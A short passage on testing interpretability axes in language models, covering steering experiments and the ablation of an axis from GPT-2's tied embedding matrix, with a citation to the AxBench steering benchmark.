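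Steering would test the names more directly. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of an axis to the hidden vector and checks whether the model's text changes as the name predicts. Liu and Han leave this to future work and recommend comparing any results with strong alternatives. They cite *AxBench*, a 2025 steering benchmark whose title includes the claim that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". An axis can therefore affect the output and still control it less well than a simpler method.

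One can test the axes of an embedding matrix in the same way. Replacing W with W(I − qq') removes axis q from every token's embedding before the first layer. A model such as GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so one has to copy the matrix and change only the input copy. Otherwise the change also affects how the model converts its last hidden vector into words, and worse predictions would not show that any layer had used the axis.
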